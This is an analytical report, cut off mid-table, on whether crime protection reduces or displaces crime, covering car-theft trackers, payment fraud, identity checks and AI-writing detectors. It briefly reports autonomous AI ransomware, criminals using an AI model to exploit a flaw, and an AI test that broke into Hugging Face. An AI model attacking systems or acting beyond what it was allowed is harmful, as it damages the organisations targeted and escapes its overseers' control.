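The best reply to the charge of exaggeration is that many of the predictions came true in 2026. In July the security company NCC Group described Jadepuffer, ransomware that can explore a network, steal passwords, copy data and encrypt systems without a person directing each step. It also changes its approach when something fails, according to Campus Technology's *AI Ransomware Can Now Run Much of an Attack Without Human Help* (2026). The withdrawn MIT paper claimed that AI was automating whole attacks "with minimal human intervention". Its data did not support that claim for 2023 and 2024, but the claim fairly describes Jadepuffer. Beaumont's 2025 retort that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing" now looks wrong too.

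According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, Google's threat researchers confirmed the first documented case of criminals using an AI model to find and exploit a previously unknown flaw, which let them get around a second login check. Fox notes in *5 Takes on Mythos* that the International AI Safety Report, a review by independent experts, discussed such risks mostly as hypothetical in 2025 but described real incidents in 2026. The break-in at Hugging Face was also a real incident, although it came from OpenAI's own test.

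These incidents rule out the strongest version of the exaggeration view, that AI attacks are a marketing invention, but they do not show how common such attacks are. Some of the best evidence comes from Anthropic's study of 832 accounts it banned for misusing its models in cyberattacks, but that number depends on how hard the company looks, and outsiders cannot repeat the count. NCC Group also sells security. Siegel's request for a way to measure criminals' use of AI is still a good one, because buyers cannot tell from a list of incidents whether AI is behind 2% of attacks or 40%.

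Even when a danger is real, the advertised product may not be the right response to it. Zach Lewis, who runs security at a university in St. Louis, told Fortune in April that he was worried about Mythos because it could let people who can't program break into systems. He advised repairing known flaws and limiting what each employee's account can do, which companies could have done before any of these models existed.

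## Whether protection reduces crime or moves it

The four views differ first on whether an attacker blocked by a product gives up or finds another victim. Criminologists have studied this question for decades in burglary and car theft, and have mostly found less displacement than people expect. The answer depends on the kind of crime and on whether criminals can tell who has protection.

### Six kinds of displacement

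Suppose a guard starts to watch a street where a thief used to steal cars. Criminologists distinguish six kinds of displacement that might follow:

- Time: the thief comes back after the guard has gone home.
- Place: the thief goes to another street.
- Target: the thief stays on the street but breaks into a house.
- Method: the thief takes the keys from the owner's coat instead of forcing the ignition.
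- Offence: the thief gives up stealing and sells drugs.
- Offender: the thief stops, and somebody else takes over the opportunity.

Most studies look for displacement to another place, because police records show where crimes happened. Researchers compare the protected area with the streets around it and with a similar area too far away for displaced crime to reach. The distant area indicates what would have happened without the protection. Here is an invented example with burglaries:

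| Area | Year before | Year after | Expected without protection | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | 100 | 60 | 90 | −30 |
| Surrounding | 80 | 88 | 72 | +16 |
| Distant | 200 | 180 | | |

Burglaries fell from 100 to 60 in the protected area and rose from 80 to 88 in the surrounding streets. They fell by 10% in the distant area, so the researchers expect that the other two areas would have seen the same fall without protection. Protection therefore seems to have prevented 30 burglaries where it operated, but 16 of them moved to the surrounding streets, leaving a net reduction of 14. Careless researchers might use the surrounding streets as the comparison instead. Because burglary rose by 10% there, they would expect 110 burglaries in the protected area and credit the protection with preventing 50, so displacement would make the product look more effective.

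Protecting one place can also reduce crime nearby, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing describes a university that installed a camera to watch its car parks. Thefts and vandalism fell from 138 to 65 in a year, and they fell just as much in the one car park that the camera did not cover. Offenders had probably heard about the camera without knowing that it missed one car park.

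### What the reviews found

In *Assessing the extent of crime displacement and diffusion of benefits*, Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that made particular crimes harder to commit. Of the 574 observations in those evaluations of whether crime had shifted, 26% showed displacement and 27% showed diffusion of benefits, meaning that crime also fell beyond the project's target. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, when displacement occurred, it tended to be smaller than the gain.

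These percentages count findings, not crimes, so a large displacement has the same weight as a slight diffusion. Two reviewers recorded whether each result was "consistent with" either effect, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing advises readers to treat the totals as a general guide. At least 47% of the observations showed neither effect. In some of those cases there was no effect, but in others the study was probably too small to detect one. In the example above, the 16 extra burglaries could easily be due to chance, since a count of about 80 often varies by eight or nine from one year to the next.

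Later reviews concentrated on hot-spot policing, which sends officers to the few streets or corners where crime is most common. Campbell Collaboration's *Hot spots policing is associated with reductions in crime* (2024) summarises 65 studies with 78 tests, 27 of them randomised trials. Crime fell modestly at the hot spots, and nearby areas were more likely to benefit than to suffer. Braga and Weisburd (2020) see little disagreement that the method works but question how much it reduces crime. The main review measured the effect in standard deviations, the usual spread between places. A fall of two crimes counts as 0.1 if places typically differ by 20 crimes, and as 1 if they differ by two, so a city cannot tell from the figure how many crimes it has prevented.

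All this is good evidence that crime doesn't always move, but weaker evidence that it rarely does. Reviews such as *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) looked for changes in nearby areas, so they would not count the crimes of a burglar who starts driving across the city or switches to fraud.

### The Bogotá experiment

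Bogotá allowed a much larger test in 2016. Blattman, Green and colleagues (*Place-Based Interventions at Scale*, 2021) randomly assigned 1,919 streets to eight months of doubled police patrols, better municipal services, both or neither. Crime fell modestly on the streets that got more attention, but in most cases it seemed to move to neighbouring streets, with property crime moving most easily.

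Blattman and colleagues estimated in a 2019 working paper that the two programmes together probably did not reduce total crime across the city by more than 2–3%. They also found suggestive evidence that homicides and rapes fell by about 5%, which would be a large benefit even if every theft had moved. They suggest that crimes with a sustained motive are more likely to move than crimes of passion. Someone who robs people for a living can walk to the next street, but a fight that the police prevent may never happen.

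The size of the experiment may explain why it found displacement that others had missed. If patrols prevent one crime on each of 1,000 streets, but all 1,000 crimes move to 20,000 other streets, the city is no safer. Yet each of those other streets gains an average of only a twentieth of a crime, too little for a small study to detect.

Fraud and extortion have a sustained motive, so the Bogotá results for theft are probably a better guide to them than the results for violent crime. But the estimates were imprecise even with 1,919 streets, and the study covered only one city.

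### Hidden and visible trackers

Research comparing commercial products against car theft shows that who benefits from them can depend on their design. Lojack is a small radio transmitter hidden in a car. If a thief takes the car, the police can switch the transmitter on and follow its signal. In the United States, nothing on the outside of a car shows whether it has one.

*Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (Ayres and Levitt, 1998) found that car theft dropped sharply where Lojack became available, while other crimes hardly changed. It estimated that the benefit to society of each additional Lojack device was fifteen times its cost. *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that every three devices in central cities prevented about one theft a year.

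An early draft of a study of Mexico, Gonzalez-Navarro's *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (2008), includes a simple model of why hiding the device matters. A thief steals a car if

B(1 − P) − JP ≥ C

where B is the payment for the car, P is the chance of failure, J is the cost of going to jail and C is the cost of the attempt. Suppose B is $1,000, J is $10,000 and C is $500, and the thief fails 2% of the time with an ordinary car and 90% of the time with a tracked one. An ordinary car is then worth $780 to the thief, so stealing it pays.

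Now suppose 5% of cars have a hidden tracker. The chance of failure with any car rises to 6.4%, the left-hand side falls to $296, and the thief stops stealing cars, so the trackers also protect people who don't have one. If the trackers are visible, the thief avoids the cars that have them and keeps stealing the rest, so the trackers protect only their owners.

A Lojack program in Mexico tested what happens when thieves can tell which cars are protected. Starting in 2001, Ford installed Lojack free in certain new models in four states. The device was hidden, but dealers advertised which models had it, so thieves knew which cars to avoid. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) used insurers' records from 1999 to 2004. It mainly compared each group of cars with its own past, because displaced thefts would have made comparisons with the states that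 received them misleading.

Thefts of cars protected by Lojack fell by 48%, from 247 a year to 128. Thefts of the same models in states without Lojack rose by about 22 a year, equal to 18% of the reduction. The risk of theft for those models rose by 156% in states within 320 kilometres and showed no clear change farther away. Gonzalez-Navarro found no clear shift to other models and suggests that thieves were supplying a market for particular spare parts.

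The 18% may be too low, because the estimates for other models are very imprecise. In the states with Lojack, thefts of other models fell by an estimated 298 a year, but the standard error of 236 gives a 95% range from 761 fewer thefts to 165 more. An increase of 97, together with the 22, would have cancelled the whole gain. The 2008 draft concluded that thieves replaced most of the thefts Lojack prevented. The study is good evidence that some thefts moved, but much weaker evidence of how many.

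### A device in every new car

An engine immobiliser stops a car from starting without the right key. The European Union made immobilisers compulsory in new cars from October 1998. Thieves could not see the device, but they could guess from a car's age whether it had one.

*The engine immobiliser* (Van Ours and Vollaard, 2016) estimates that immobilisers cut car theft by 40%, after accounting for thefts that shifted to cars without them. Preventing one theft took 34 immobilisers at €50 each, or €1,700. Before accounting for that shift, the reduction was at least 60%, according to *The great American car crime decline* (Farrell, 2025), so displacement offset about a third of it.

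Displacement offsets less of the benefit of immobilisers as older cars are scrapped. In van Ours and Vollaard's 2013 draft, theft was 72% lower for cars with an immobiliser and about 26% higher for older cars, though the second figure is imprecise. If both groups began with the same risk, total theft would fall by 23% when half of all cars have an immobiliser and by 62% when nine in ten do. A study of the early years would therefore overstate how serious displacement turned out to be.

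General Motors began fitting immobilisers to its most stolen models in 1986. In Farrell's American data, the theft rate for new cars of these models fell from 9.5 per 1,000 in 1983–88 to 2.1 in 1992–95, while the rate for similar models without the device only went from 4.5 to 4.3. If thieves had simply switched to the similar models, the theft rate for those models should have risen.

Some thieves probably switched to other makes. As General Motors and Ford protected their riskiest cars, theft rates rose for Chryslers and Hondas. By 1994 five of the ten riskiest models were Chryslers. Chrysler and Honda later fitted immobilisers too, and American car theft fell by about 80% between 1990 and 2020. Farrell credits the immobiliser with the entire fall. The comparison of models is strong evidence that immobilisers had a large effect, but it covers only new cars up to 1995 and cannot rule out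 other causes of the 30-year decline.

### Which protection brings in customers

Visible protection can divert criminals to people who don't have it, who may then buy it themselves. Gonzalez-Navarro argues that introducing Lojack in one area therefore raises demand in neighbouring ones, so a company may do best to expand from region to region. Thefts of Chryslers and Hondas rose before those companies adopted immobilisers, which fits this pattern.

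Neither case proves that displacement produced the sales. Ford gained no market share from Lojack and ended the programme in 2006. The company that ran Lojack in Mexico then sold it to any buyer and expanded nationwide, but it also advertised heavily. American carmakers had other reasons to fit immobilisers, including a law that spared them the expense of marking car parts if they installed a good anti-theft device.

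Hidden protection, such as the Lojack car tracker, makes even people who do not buy it safer, so they have less reason to buy it. A Lojack owner's car is as likely to be stolen as anyone else's. The owner benefits only because the police recover 95% of these cars, compared with roughly 60% of stolen cars overall, and because the average loss is about $1,000 instead of $4,000. If the chance of theft is 3% a year, that saving is worth $90 a year to an uninsured owner. Each device also prevents a third of a theft on average, which is worth about $1,300 to other people. NBER puts the buyer's share of the benefit at less than 10% and concludes that the market will supply far too few of these devices.

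Some buyers would prefer visible protection. A Lojack customer who commented on Crooked Timber's *Lojack as a collective good* (2004) had asked the salesperson for a warning sticker. The salesperson replied that thieves who knew about the device would tear the car apart to find it. A sticker might have helped that owner, but if every Lojack car had one, thieves could have picked out the cars without Lojack.

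Visible protection does not always harm the neighbours. Since 1999, the Netherlands has required burglary-proof windows and doors in all new homes. Van Ours and Vollaard, in *Does Regulation of Built-in Security Reduce Crime?*, found that this cut the annual burglary rate in new homes by 26%, from 1.1% to 0.8%. Burglars also seemed to avoid older homes right beside them, perhaps because the whole street had become less promising. The effect on older homes in general was unclear.

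Fraudsters may not know at first which banks use an AI fraud filter, but they can find out by sending small test payments to many banks. If the filter's seller puts a badge on its customers' websites, fraudsters can identify those banks without testing.

### Criminals who learn

The quickest way for criminals to respond to protection is to move elsewhere, but some stay and find a way around it, which can take years. In *Can We Make Crime Prevention Adaptive by Learning from Other Evolutionary Struggles?*, the criminologist Paul Ekblom (1999) argues that in the short term crime "merely gets shunted around a little", but that over a longer period inventive offenders develop new methods, designers respond, and the two sides evolve together like predators and prey.

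Ekblom's main example is the safe. By 1900 manufacturers were using manganese steel to resist drills and fire. After the First World War, thieves cut through it with oxyacetylene torches, so manufacturers added layers of copper to carry the heat away. Thieves then attacked the locks, and after the Second World War they used drills with carbide and diamond tips. Manufacturers introduced tougher laminates and better alarms, until most safe-crackers lacked the money and skill to continue.

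The contest between safe-makers and safe-crackers nearly ended, with the safe-makers ahead, although Ekblom describes such contests as escalating indefinitely. This is an encouraging precedent for people who expect AI to favour defence, but it took about a century, and Ekblom does not say what the safe-crackers did next.

Ekblom also expected faster technological change to shorten the "breathing space" before criminals get around a new defence. Ekblom's later article *Future Imperfect* adds that electronic communication spreads criminals' methods more quickly, which makes knowledge of what works a "wasting asset". One of its examples is a mathematics student who cracked a satellite television company's security code and posted the procedure on the internet.

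The history of car security suggests that how long a protection works depends more on how hard it is to get around than on when it was introduced. American ignition locks became compulsory around 1969 and worked well until thieves learned to break them in the 1980s. Marking car parts with identifying numbers cut theft by up to 20% at first, but the effect had gone by the time the cars were two years old, apparently because professional thieves learned to remove the marks. Immobilisers arrived later and lasted longer, as thieves took about ten years to find a way of reprogramming the car's electronics.

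An evaluation that ended after a year or two would have missed most of this and rated the ignition lock and the immobiliser, and perhaps marked parts, as lasting successes. Card fraud losses also fell after new checks and later rose again in other forms, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing. Short studies can therefore exaggerate displacement, which often fades, and miss criminals' slower adaptation to new protections.

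In 1999 Ekblom also foresaw software agents that would search for loopholes in financial systems, and criminals who would misuse tools made for testing internet security. In the same article, Ekblom warned that hired protectors can develop their own agenda, citing the Britons who, "to their ultimate regret", brought in Saxons to defend them against raiders after the Roman army left.

### Why online crime may move more easily

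Studies of street crime are an uncertain guide to online crime, partly because distance limits online offenders much less. Car thieves have to travel, which is probably why the rise in Mexico was clearest in the nearest states, but a fraudster can reach a bank in another country as easily as one next door. Researchers studying online crime therefore have no surrounding area to check for displaced crime and no distant area they can assume is unaffected.

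Automation makes switching targets even easier. A burglar risks meeting the owner or the police at every house he tries, but a program can try 10,000 accounts overnight without exposing its operator to that risk. Displacement is also hard to see because there are so many targets. If 10,000 blocked attacks spread over a million other firms, each firm's chance of an extra attack is one in a hundred, and none of them will notice a trend.

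Online attackers cannot always switch targets. An attack on one company's software may not work on another's, just as car thieves in Mexico kept to certain models, and a fraudster who knows one country's banks may not know how to get money out of another's. Online protection could also benefit unprotected targets more than street protection does, if attackers know that many firms have good defences but cannot tell which.

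An experiment could settle much of this by varying how many firms in a market have protection. Researchers could take 40 fairly separate markets, such as small firms in 40 countries, and randomly assign half to high coverage and half to low. They would give a fraud filter to 80% of firms in the high-coverage markets and 20% in the others, choosing the firms at random, and compare the firms without a filter. If those firms suffered 60 successful frauds per 1,000 where filters were common and 50 where they were rare, the extra ten would be displacement. A lower number where filters were common would indicate diffusion. Total losses across all firms would show whether crime had fallen or only moved.

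The researchers could test the effect of visibility by having half of the protected firms in some markets announce their filters. They would need to follow all the firms for at least five years to detect adaptation, and to record which unprotected firms later bought a filter and whether they had been attacked first. The street studies mostly lack that last measurement, which is needed to estimate how much of a seller's growth comes from displaced crime. A vendor would need records from banks, payment networks or the police, because it seldom sees attacks on firms that are not its customers.

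## Payment fraud and identity checks

Bank records can be used to test whether fraud protection creates its own demand. Banks track the money criminals steal and the payments customers make, and they know roughly when each new defence arrived. Their figures show that fraudsters repeatedly change methods, but give much weaker evidence that protection has led to more fraud overall.

### How a fraud score works

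When someone pays by card, the bank's software has a fraction of a second to decide whether to approve the payment. It turns the payment into a list of features, such as the amount, the time of day, the shop's country, whether the customer has used this device before and how many payments the card has made in the past hour. A model trained on past payments, each labelled honest or fraudulent, uses these features to estimate the probability of fraud. If that probability is above a threshold, the bank blocks the payment or asks for more proof.

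If a missed fraud costs a bank L and a false positive costs it C in lost fees and annoyed customers, the bank should block a payment when the probability of fraud exceeds C/(C + L). If C is £5, this threshold is about 5% for a £100 payment and 0.5% for a £1,000 payment.

Suppose a bank handles a million payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, and can choose between two settings:

| | Frauds stopped | Honest payments blocked | Total cost if each fraud takes £100 | Total cost if each fraud takes £1,000 |
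|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 0 | £100,000 | £1,000,000 |
| Lenient | 700 | 3,000 | £45,000 | £315,000 |
| Strict | 900 | 20,000 | £110,000 | £200,000 |

Because fraud is rare, the strict setting blocks about 22 honest payments for every fraud it stops. This is worthwhile for large frauds, but for small ones it costs more than having no filter. A sensible bank is therefore lenient with small payments, which gives fraudsters a reason to steal in small amounts.

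The model also learns from incomplete data. A bank seldom finds out whether a payment it blocked was really fraudulent, and it may hear about a scam only months after the victim paid.

### From copied cards to stolen codes

A card's magnetic stripe holds fixed data, so a criminal who copies it can make a working duplicate. A chip produces a new code for each payment, which makes copied data useless at a chip terminal. In Britain, losses to counterfeit cards fell from £36.9 million in 2016 to £4.7 million in 2025, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks. Criminals typically use the remaining counterfeits in countries that have not yet adopted the chip, which is an example of geographic displacement.

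Chips don't protect online purchases, where a thief needs only the card's details. Between 2016 and 2018, British losses from counterfeit cards fell by £21 million, while losses from remote purchases rose by £74 million. Chips are usually said to have pushed fraud online, but that would explain little more than a quarter of this rise even if all £21 million had moved to remote purchases. But most of the switch to chips happened before 2016, so these figures may miss the main shift.

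American data fit the usual account even less well. The United States moved to chip cards in 2015, which should have reduced fraud in shops. Yet the Kansas City Fed, a regional US central bank, reports that fraud rates on debit cards in networks such as Visa and Mastercard rose in shops and online from 2015 to 2021. It also reports that in-person fraud on those networks took 14.2 cents of every $100 in 2023, compared with 0.7 cents for cards in the European Economic Area. One reason may be that a chip alone does not stop a thief from using a stolen card, and American fraud with lost or stolen cards kept rising.

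The next defence, aimed at online payments, was strong customer authentication, which EU law has required for many electronic payments since 2020. Customers must give two separate proofs of identity, such as a password and a code sent to their phone. The European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* found that card payments without it had twice the fraud rate of those with it, even when both sides of the payment were in the EEA. This is not a fair test of authentication, because banks choose when to require it. For bank transfers, the fraud rate was higher with authentication than without, probably because banks require it for riskier transfers.

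Payment firms with low fraud rates are also allowed to use fraud scores to waive authentication for remote payments they consider low-risk. In 2024, payments exempted this way had a fraud rate of 0.08% to 0.09%, about the same as remote card payments in general. The scoring seems to have worked well, since these payments had less protection. But most other kinds of exempt remote payment had higher fraud rates, and the EBA and ECB suggest that fraudsters may be targeting payments likely to qualify for an exemption.

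In Britain, which phased in similar checks, losses on remote purchases fell from £452.6 million in 2020 to £360.5 million in 2023. By 2025 they had risen to £423.5 million, reversing about two thirds of the fall. UK Finance reports that criminals now trick customers into revealing their one-time codes, then make a purchase or add the card to a digital wallet. The average remote purchase fraud has shrunk from £300 in 2016 to £132, as one would expect if criminals were trying to stay below a threshold. People also make more small purchases online than they used to, which may explain some of the decline.

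### When victims send the money themselves

A fraudster who persuades the customer to make the payment does not need to steal codes. The customer uses their usual phone in their usual location and passes every authentication check, so many of the features in a fraud score look normal.

British banks divide these scams into two groups. In the first, the victim means to pay a real solicitor or builder, but a criminal substitutes another account number. In the second, the victim pays the person he intended to pay, but the investment is fake or the car doesn't exist. Banks now compare the name the customer types with the name on the receiving account, which can expose the first kind of scam but not the second.

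Losses in 2025 changed as expected from this difference. Losses from redirected payments fell by about £21 million, while losses from dishonest payees rose by about £113 million, to £437 million. Some victims of investment scams take years to realise what has happened, so part of this rise comes from payments made in earlier years.

Across the EEA, transfers in which the fraudster manipulated the payer rose from 65% of the value of fraudulent bank transfers in 2023 to 74% in 2024. Total transfer fraud grew by 24% that year, to €2.5 billion. Manipulation therefore grew by about €540 million, while all other transfer fraud fell by only about €55 million. Displacement from older methods could account for about a tenth of the growth in manipulation, or somewhat more if those methods would otherwise have kept growing.

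American consumers reported $15.9 billion in fraud losses in 2025, up nearly 430% since 2020, according to *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), testimony from the FTC, the US consumer protection agency. The agency attributes the trend largely to more people reporting losses of $100,000 or more. Payments in general cannot have grown nearly that fast, so the scams, people's willingness to report them, or both must have changed.

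### Losses relative to payments

People now make far more electronic payments than they did ten years ago, so fraud can grow in total while each payment becomes safer. Official and industry figures give these rates:

| Fraud per 100 units of currency paid | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| UK cards | 8.4p (2016) | 5.7p (2025) |
| All EEA payments | 0.2 cents (2022) | 0.2 cents (2024) |
| US debit cards | 7.8 cents (2011) | 17.6 cents (2023) |

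The American figures come from the Federal Reserve's *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs* (2025), as quoted in ICBA's *Fed report* (2025), and cover the larger banks that US fee rules apply to. The rows are not comparable, because the European figure includes huge transfers between companies. Fraud in the EEA rose by 17% in 2024 to €4.2 billion, but the European figure is rounded so heavily that a rise from 0.18 to 0.21 cents would appear as 0.2 both times.

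American debit cards became less safe, British cards became safer, and Europe's overall fraud rate shows no clear change. The British result suggests that protection does not always cause more fraud than it stops.

British card fraud losses fell from £618 million in 2016 to £595 million in 2025, even though card spending, inferred from the fraud rates, grew by about 42%. That growth alone would have raised losses by more than £250 million, but two changes more than offset it. Attempted fraud, which is the fraud that succeeded plus the fraud banks say they prevented, fell from about 21.8p to 18.5p per £100 spent. Better filters also cut the share of attempted fraud that succeeded from 39% to 31%.

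However, the number of cases more than doubled, from 1.8 million to 3.8 million. Criminals are taking less money from many more cards, and most of the cardholders get a refund but still have to replace the card. The estimate of attempted fraud also depends on the banks' counts of the fraud they prevented, which may include honest payments they blocked by mistake.

Comparisons over short periods can mislead even when the data are sound. Austria's central bank (OeNB, 2026) reports losses of €50.8 million for the first half of 2026, 12% more than a year earlier but 27% less than in the previous six months. A company selling fraud detection could quote the increase, while a bank defending its record could quote the decrease.

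### Checking faces, documents and voices

Fraudsters also need accounts, either to borrow in someone else's name or to receive stolen money. Banks that open accounts online therefore ask applicants to photograph an identity document and then their own face. Software reads the document and looks for signs of tampering. It also converts the faces in the document and the selfie into lists of numbers and measures how far apart they are. If the distance is below a threshold, the software treats the faces as a match. As with a fraud score, a looser threshold lets in more impostors and a stricter one turns away more honest applicants.

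A face match does not show that a live person is in front of the camera, because a criminal could hold up a photograph. Providers therefore added liveness checks, which may ask the applicant to turn their head or may look for the texture of real skin. Synthetic video can imitate both, and a criminal can feed it directly into the app as though the phone had just recorded it, so providers also began checking whether the phone and its camera are genuine. Similarly, a program can now copy a voice from a short recording, so a bank that recognises callers by voice may also need to check the phone they are calling from.

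Some of these contests can end. Many passports contain a chip with a digital signature from the issuing government, which a phone can read. An image generator cannot forge that signature, just as a copied magnetic stripe does not work at a chip terminal. The criminal would have to steal a real passport and then pass the face check.

Vendors describe synthetic faces as a growing danger. In their foreword to UK Finance's report, staff of BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin warn that criminals use deepfakes when opening accounts and feed fake selfies into identity checks. Both companies sell fraud detection, and the foreword gives no rate for either kind of attack.

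The banks' own loss figures are less alarming. Losses from criminals opening card accounts in other people's names fell by 17% in 2025, to £16.1 million, and have halved since 2023, although the number of cases has barely changed. Even if deepfakes had caused all of these losses, that would be just over 1% of British payment fraud. Telephone banking fraud fell by 53% to £7.9 million, the lowest on record. UK Finance partly credits voice recognition, though fewer customers bank by phone now. If criminals were routinely using cloned voices to get past these checks, losses should have gone up.

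These figures could still understate the problem. A criminal who opens an account with a fake face may use it only to receive money from scam victims, and the banks would then record the loss as a scam.

Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) estimates that Americans lost $6.3 billion in 2025 to fraud that used AI, about 4% of their estimated losses to all online crime. The advocacy group calculated that total by multiplying the losses people reported to the FBI by about seven. If it used the same multiplier for AI fraud, victims reported roughly $0.9 billion. Victims cannot always tell whether a voice or face was synthetic, so the true share could be well above or below 4%.

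### World ID

Sam Altman co-founded OpenAI, whose models can write and speak like people. He also co-founded Tools for Humanity, the company behind World ID, which proves that a user is a person. World ID is therefore an especially clear example for people who suspect the AI industry of creating its own demand.

A person enrols by looking into the Orb, a metal sphere that photographs the face and irises. The Orb turns the iris pattern into a code and compares it with the codes of everyone already enrolled. If the code is new, the person receives a World ID on their phone. They can later use this ID to prove to a website that they are a unique human without revealing who they are. Because the company controls the Orb's camera, a criminal cannot feed it a synthetic video as easily as they could a phone's camera.

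Irises are more distinctive than faces, which matters because the system must compare each newcomer with everyone already enrolled. If two different people's codes matched by accident once in a billion comparisons, a newcomer to a system of 10 million people would have about a 1% chance of a false match. With a billion people enrolled, each newcomer would have one false match on average.

At the 2023 launch, Altman and the company's chief executive, Alex Blania, argued that the world would need a reliable way to tell humans from AI online while protecting privacy. They suggested it might one day help distribute income generated by AI. In spring 2025, the company reported about 12 million verified people, just over 1% of the billion it hopes to reach. It had also arranged a trial with Tinder's owner to use the technology in dating, a more immediate use than distributing income.

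Critics say that Altman stands to gain from a problem that OpenAI makes worse. They also object to the biometric data collection by the company behind World ID, which often offered cryptocurrency to people in poorer countries in exchange for scans. Authorities in Kenya, Spain and Hong Kong ordered it to stop scanning, and Brazil banned it from paying people for scans. The company replies that it does not keep the images and that nobody can trace a World ID back to a name.

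The first objection is right about the incentive, but its causal claim is weaker. Tools for Humanity was founded in 2019, three years before ChatGPT's release, which suggests that its founders foresaw the demand. But many other companies also make programs that imitate people, so websites would probably want proof that their users are human even if OpenAI had never existed. OpenAI and Tools for Humanity are also separate companies, and a sale by one is not revenue for the other.

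World ID would do little about the frauds that cost the most, such as fake investments, because both the seller and the victim are human. A criminal could also pay somebody to enrol and hand over the phone. World ID is better suited to stopping one person from opening thousands of accounts.

### Adaptation or growth?

Payment data support adaptation better than the other three routes to self-sustaining demand. Criminals responded to one-time codes by asking customers for them, and to name checks by moving towards scams in which the name is correct. The data also give some support to displacement, since criminals use copied cards in countries without chips, and the fraud rate on European cards is about 17 times higher for payments outside the EEA than for domestic ones. National totals cannot show whether fraudsters leave a well-protected bank for a weaker one. The loss figures contain little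 sign that AI companies have created much of the threat, although the scam losses could include some from deepfakes.

Sellers can influence what buyers believe about fraud. BioCatch, which sells fraud detection software, reports that scam attempts at nine British institutions rose by 62% in 2025, while confirmed scams across the industry rose by 7%. Both figures can be true if banks stopped more attempts or if BioCatch's software began to recognise more of them. A bank that sees only the first figure will probably buy more fraud detection than a bank that sees both.

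None of this shows that adaptation led to sales, because the loss data do not record what banks bought. Banks may even have little reason to respond. Customers bore about 85% of the losses on fraudulent bank transfers in the EEA in 2024, according to EBA (2025), so an increase in scams could cost a bank there little unless the law made it reimburse victims.

Growth in online payments is the main rival explanation, but whether it accounts for the rise in fraud can depend on whether fraud is measured by number or by value. In the EU countries with full data, the number of instant transfers rose by 98% between 2022 and 2024 while the number of fraudulent ones rose by 175%, so a larger share of transfers was fraudulent. Over the same period, the total value of instant transfers grew by 74% and the value of fraudulent ones by 59%, so fraud made up a smaller share of the money transferred.

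To separate the two explanations, researchers need to know how many frauds criminals attempt. Suppose a bank handles 10 million payments, of which 10,000 are attempted frauds, and 30% of those attempts succeed. That makes 3,000 successful frauds. If payments double and both rates stay the same, successful frauds double to 6,000. They also reach 6,000 if payments stay the same but criminals learn a trick that doubles their success rate. Published losses would look identical, but there would be 20,000 attempts in the first case and 10,000 in the second.

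Banks could supply these counts separately for each payment method, along with the date each bank switched on a new defence. If fraudsters adapted, their success rate would drop at the banks with the defence and later recover, while other banks would see no such pattern. To correct for false positives, banks could let through a small random sample of the low-value payments they would normally block and count how many customers complain. The banks' purchase records would show whether they bought another product once the success rate recovered.

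## Detecting AI writing, bots and unwanted content

A bank learns of many frauds from customer complaints, but a teacher who runs an essay through an AI detector may never learn who wrote it. The best evidence on these detectors therefore comes from experiments in which researchers know who wrote each passage.

### How a detector scores a passage

Like a fraud filter, an AI detector gives each passage a score and flags it if the score reaches a threshold. Some detectors base the score on perplexity, a measure of how much the words surprise a language model. If the model gave the n words of a passage the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the perplexity is

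(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A passage has a perplexity of 10 if a language model gave each word a one-in-ten chance. Language models tend to produce likely words, so low perplexity suggests that a machine wrote the text. According to Epoch AI, GPTZero relies on perplexity and on how much it varies across the text. Pangram and Originality.ai instead train classifiers on examples of human and AI writing.

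Perplexity-based detectors can fail badly on text from newer models. In *Humanized but Still True?*, Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) had 2026 models rewrite news and speeches from US federal agencies. When two such detectors compared a random rewrite with a random human original, they rated the rewrite as more machine-like only 37% and 39% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The test was unusual because the models were told to write in an exaggeratedly formal style.

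### Selling to both sides

The first AI detector appeared in January 2023, according to the University of Kentucky, and dozens have followed. Other companies began selling "humanisers", which rewrite AI text so that detectors classify it as human. Some teachers then started checking a document's version history, where a thousand words appearing at once suggests pasting. These checks created a market for autotypers, which enter text slowly and add invented typos, according to The Star's *Student cheating is becoming impossible to detect in an AI era* (2026). Few people would buy an autotyper if nobody checked version histories.

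Some companies sell a generator, a detector and a rewriter together. QuillBot, which has an AI writer, tells users of its *AI Detector* to "rewrite sections flagged as AI-generated if needed" and offers them its Humanizer and Paraphraser. Free users get one card explaining what to change, while subscribers get unlimited cards. Premium costs $19.95 a month or $99.95 a year.

Grammarly's paid plan can write a full essay and then run it through a humaniser, according to the University at Buffalo. In January 2026 Grammarly described a new tool, available in its own AI detector, that shows students which phrases a detector may flag and suggests changes. Grammarly promotes it as a remedy for false positives. The company also has a tool that helps professors check how a student wrote a document. An executive at Grammarly's parent company called the race between detection and evasion "ultimately,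 a dead end", The Star reports.

A company that sells both AI detectors and tools that rewrite AI text to sound human earns money whichever product is more effective at the time. Selling both does not prove bad faith, because some people use rewriters without meaning to deceive anyone. A marketer may want an AI draft to sound less stiff, for example, and Microsoft's *How to use AI detectors and humanizer tools* recommends rewriters for that purpose.

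### Is detection winning?

Early detectors of AI writing were poor. In 2023 OpenAI released one that caught 26% of AI text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text, and withdrew it within six months. Three newer studies found much better results, at least for undisguised AI text.

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, reviews, novels and résumés. They had four AI models write a counterpart to each passage and disguised these with the rewriter StealthGPT. Epoch AI tested June 2026 versions of the detectors on 495 human passages and on text from three newer models. Epoch AI disguised AI text by giving a model five pieces by an author to imitate. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, used 642 research abstracts, AI versions of them and the rewriter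 Undetectable AI.

| Study | Detector | Human text flagged | Undisguised AI text missed | Disguised AI text missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
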